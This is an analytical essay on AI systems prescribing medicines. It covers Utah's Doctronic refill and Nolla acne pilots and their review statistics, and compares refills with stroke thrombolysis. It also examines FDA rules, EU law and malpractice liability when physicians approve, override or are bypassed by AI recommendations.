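The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the programme only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April (press reports mention a March letter), 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that someone must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses need adjusting and new drug interactions appear. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed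 out that a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers the board's concern about the first phase but not about the later phases, which were the programme's main purpose.

Physicians were still reviewing every order in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Agreement rose to 97% when a renewal was counted as appropriate if either physician accepted it.

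That second figure is biased in the AI's favor. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician accepted 91, and the second accepted about 6 of the other 9. Nobody reviewed the 91 again, so the extra review could only raise the score. The physicians also worked for Doctronic.

*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) gives later figures in a November essay drawing on reporting by KUER, a Utah radio station. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The 72% presumably covers only requests that reached a recommendation. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. The company reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its data for the state.

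The original agreement was for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement. According to the essay, the review of the first 250 requests applies to each group of medicines, which may explain why the first phase has lasted so long.

### The acne programme

In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI system write initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the programme has three stages of physician review. For now, doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

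The state seems to have learned from the first programme. Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require patients to settle disputes by individual arbitration instead of in court. Researchers criticised these terms in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using terms that limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. The agreement lasts 12 months from the day the service opens to customers.

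### Why a refill is different from an emergency drug

Neither programme tests a decision like thrombolysis.

| | Refill of a long-term drug | Clot-dissolving drug for stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier decision | A clinician chose the drug, and the patient has been taking it | Nobody has yet decided to treat |
| Cost of asking a physician | Usually a short wait, often with tablets left | Brain tissue dies every minute |
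| Chance to correct a mistake | The patient can stop taking the tablets | None after a tenecteplase injection |
| Other checks | The patient and the pharmacist | Bedside staff, but the patient may be unable to speak |

Refills can still be dangerous. In an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Alan Smith, the physician who chairs the licensing board, points out that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Refusing a refill can also do harm, since someone who runs out of apixaban, a blood thinner, may have a stroke.

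But Doctronic's system can err toward caution because most patients it refuses unnecessarily probably lose little by waiting for a doctor. Physicians thought 31% of its refusals were unnecessary, or about 9 of every 100 cases. If stroke software sent the same share of patients to a physician unnecessarily and each waited five minutes, each would lose about nine days of healthy life by the earlier estimate.

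The three phases would also be too short for a dangerous drug. If physicians reviewed 250 cases and found no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. That rate may be acceptable for an acne cream, but a serious error with thrombolysis could kill the patient.

As in stroke care, the AI in these programmes may lack information it needs about the patient. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers note that Doctronic's public materials do not show whether its system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In May, the state's AI office examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records, and compared the risks in emergency, urgent and chronic care (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Even full access would show that the woman on apixaban had renewed her prescription, but not whether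 she had taken this morning's tablet.

### The federal bill and the FDA

Utah can suspend only its own rules. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would change federal law so that AI could count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs, if the state authorised it to prescribe and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), the bill does not specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician must review the AI's decisions. A state could therefore let AI prescribe an acne cream, a clot-dissolving drug or both, with or without a physician's sign-off.

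David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. A similar bill he introduced in 2023 never left committee. The new bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The FDA doesn't license prescribers, but it regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

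In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption. The agency became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But it still holds that software for time-critical decisions generally falls outside the exemption, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning.

Almost any AI for thrombolysis would therefore be a device. Software that reads the brain scan analyses an image. A language model that reads only the written record does not, but its advice is still time-critical. Software that starts the treatment itself does more than give advice.

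A product that counts as a device can still act autonomously, as defibrillators do, but its maker normally needs the FDA's permission to sell it for that use. The guidance is also a warning for hospitals that rely on sign-off, because a physician with too little time to check advice also has too little time to check a proposal she must approve.

How strictly the FDA will enforce its position is less clear. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, yet Doctronic was already operating. Doctronic treats its service as medical practice, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. A hospital that let software inject tenecteplase would find it much harder to argue that the software was a matter of medical practice for states to regulate.

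### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include most AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and the setting where people use it.

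Article 14 does not require a physician to approve each decision. It requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. A hospital could therefore argue that a veto window satisfies Article 14. The argument would be weak for tenecteplase if nobody had seen the proposal before the injection, because a stop button cannot undo an injection.

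These duties were to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The digital omnibus, a set of amendments that EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026, moves the date to 2 August 2028. Emergency triage systems are also on a separate list of high-risk uses, for which the new date is 2 December 2027. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly. Any such rules would then have to come from device law.

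An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may matter sooner. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. When such a decision uses health data, it generally requires either the person's explicit consent or a law that permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Stroke teams can treat a patient who is unable to consent, but this does not permit software to make the decision without the team.

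### When the physician approves a wrong recommendation

Suppose the software proposes tenecteplase for the woman on apixaban, a physician approves it, and she bleeds. In an American malpractice case, her family would have to show that the physician gave worse care than a reasonably competent physician would have, and that this caused the harm. The bleed alone would not prove substandard care, because some patients bleed after a correct decision.

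The physician could not defend herself just by saying that the software recommended the drug. If the medication list showed apixaban and she approved the proposal without asking about the last dose, the family would have a strong case. If she asked, found that the daughter didn't know, and weighed the risks with a neurologist, she could probably find experts to support her, since competent teams disagree about how to treat such patients.

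The family could also sue the hospital, as the physician's employer or for choosing and maintaining the software badly. Suing the developer is harder because American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and because the developer can argue that its duty was to warn the physician, who made the decision. Sign-off may therefore shift blame for the developer's error to the physician, who had five minutes to find it.

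Europe's new product liability directive is changing this balance. It counts software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient will be able to claim against the maker of defective software without proving that the maker was careless.

### When the physician overrides a right recommendation

Suppose the physician refuses the drug and the woman is left disabled. If the refusal was reasonable on the facts available, the physician should not be liable, even if the software was right. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that the law mostly protects physicians who follow the usual standard of care, whatever the AI recommends. They worried that this would encourage physicians to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do.

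Juries may be more likely to side against a physician who rejected a correct AI finding. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, American adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, compared with about 73% when AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, but the difference between 50% and 56% could be due to chance.

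In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge physicians who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose, after which the patient was harmed. Participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect physicians in the same way.

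In both studies, people read short stories alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. But the results suggest that a recorded AI recommendation can become evidence against a physician who rejects it. This may matter most for borderline patients, because the physician has no agreed standard of care to cite.

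Stroke physicians already have reason to fear lawsuits over patients they did not treat. In 29 of the 33 American lawsuits over thrombolysis that Bryan Liang and Justin Zivin collected in 2008, the complaint was that the patient had not received the drug. A physician has a legal reason to approve the software's proposal, as well as a psychological one, if the record will show it alongside her refusal. A note of the fact behind her refusal, such as an empty pill box, would be a much better defence than an unexplained "no".

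### When nobody asked the physician

If software alone gives the drug and the woman bleeds, no physician made a decision about her. Her family would have to look at who wrote the treatment criteria, who built the system, who switched it on, and who ignored reports of errors. Nonalgorithmic describes the same problem with refills. When a physician wrongly renews a prescription, a named person with a licence and an insurer is responsible. When Doctronic's system does it, responsibility could fall on the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy, or the patient who accepted the terms.

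If the family argued that the hospital should have required a physician's approval, they would usually have to show that a physician would more likely than not have stopped the injection. If physicians catch only about a third of wrong answers, as in the dermatology experiment, the hospital could reply that asking a physician probably would not have helped. Some states allow compensation for a lost chance of a better outcome, which would suit this case better.

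The developer may have a further defence. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that patients generally cannot bring many kinds of state lawsuit over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. Makers of devices that went through a less strict review do not get the same protection. If thrombolysis software passed the strictest review, a patient it harmed might have little claim against its maker, even though no physician had been involved.

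It would be fairer to settle responsibility before the first patient is treated. The American Medical Association (AMA) has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. Utah has partly followed this approach. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), Doctronic must have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI's clinical output. But the agreement excuses Doctronic from the usual duty to keep patients' medical records and make them available, so the insurance may be of limited help to patients who need those records to support a claim.

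### Keeping AI advisory

Professional bodies mostly want physicians to keep making the decisions. The AMA has warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and the American College of Physicians wants AI to complement clinicians' reasoning, not replace it. Ashiq and colleagues, who reviewed emergency AI, oppose autonomous decisions because models produce false information and emergency staff have little time to notice it. Smith also wants physicians to decide, because patients change between visits and a physician who sees them can find out.

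Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, thinks the resistance comes mainly from the economic fears of physicians and other health workers. Even if he is right about their motives, their worries about patients could still be justified. A stronger objection to their position is that waiting also harms patients. For a patient with a clear stroke, a mandatory check can take away more healthy life than it saves, and a rural hospital may have nobody to perform it at night. Physicians also have less control than the word "advisory" suggests when they accept advice almost automatically.

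### Extending autonomy as evidence grows

The Center for Data Innovation wants states to test autonomous systems under supervision, because a trial can reveal which steps in the usual process protect patients and which only cause delay. Doctronic's founders say many people go without medicines because renewing prescriptions is too much trouble. Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, is more cautious. He told MedPage Today, in a story ABC News republished, that AI prescribing could be a good thing with proper testing and regulation, but that "this has to be proven and shown."

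This approach depends on who produces the evidence and what they measure. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania does not oppose AI prescribing, but he thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. He says the state mostly accepted the company's word. Doctronic's main results measure agreement with physicians, not whether patients were healthier. After about three months, the office acknowledged on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had no robust evidence of benefit. It had left most measures of benefit for later phases.

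Agreement with physicians would be an even worse test for thrombolysis, because hospitals' practices differ so much. Good results in clear cases would also be little evidence about patients taking a direct oral anticoagulant (DOAC), so the AI's autonomy should expand one group of patients at a time, using evidence from that group.

### An override in every case

Others would accept a system that acts first, as long as a person can always stop or reverse it. Article 14 comes close to this. Amiot and Potier want quick overrides for triage software, and Utah lets patients and pharmacists send any refill to a physician. An override lets the system act quickly when nobody objects, and lets someone who notices an unexpected problem intervene.

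But an override helps only if someone is watching, understands the situation and has enough time to act. A pharmacist can hold a doubtful refill for a day, but a physician who is busy with another patient may miss the whole countdown to a tenecteplase injection. The hospital might then blame her for not using an override she had no real chance to use. When a mistake would be irreversible, physicians must have enough time to override the AI, which makes the override hard to distinguish from sign-off.
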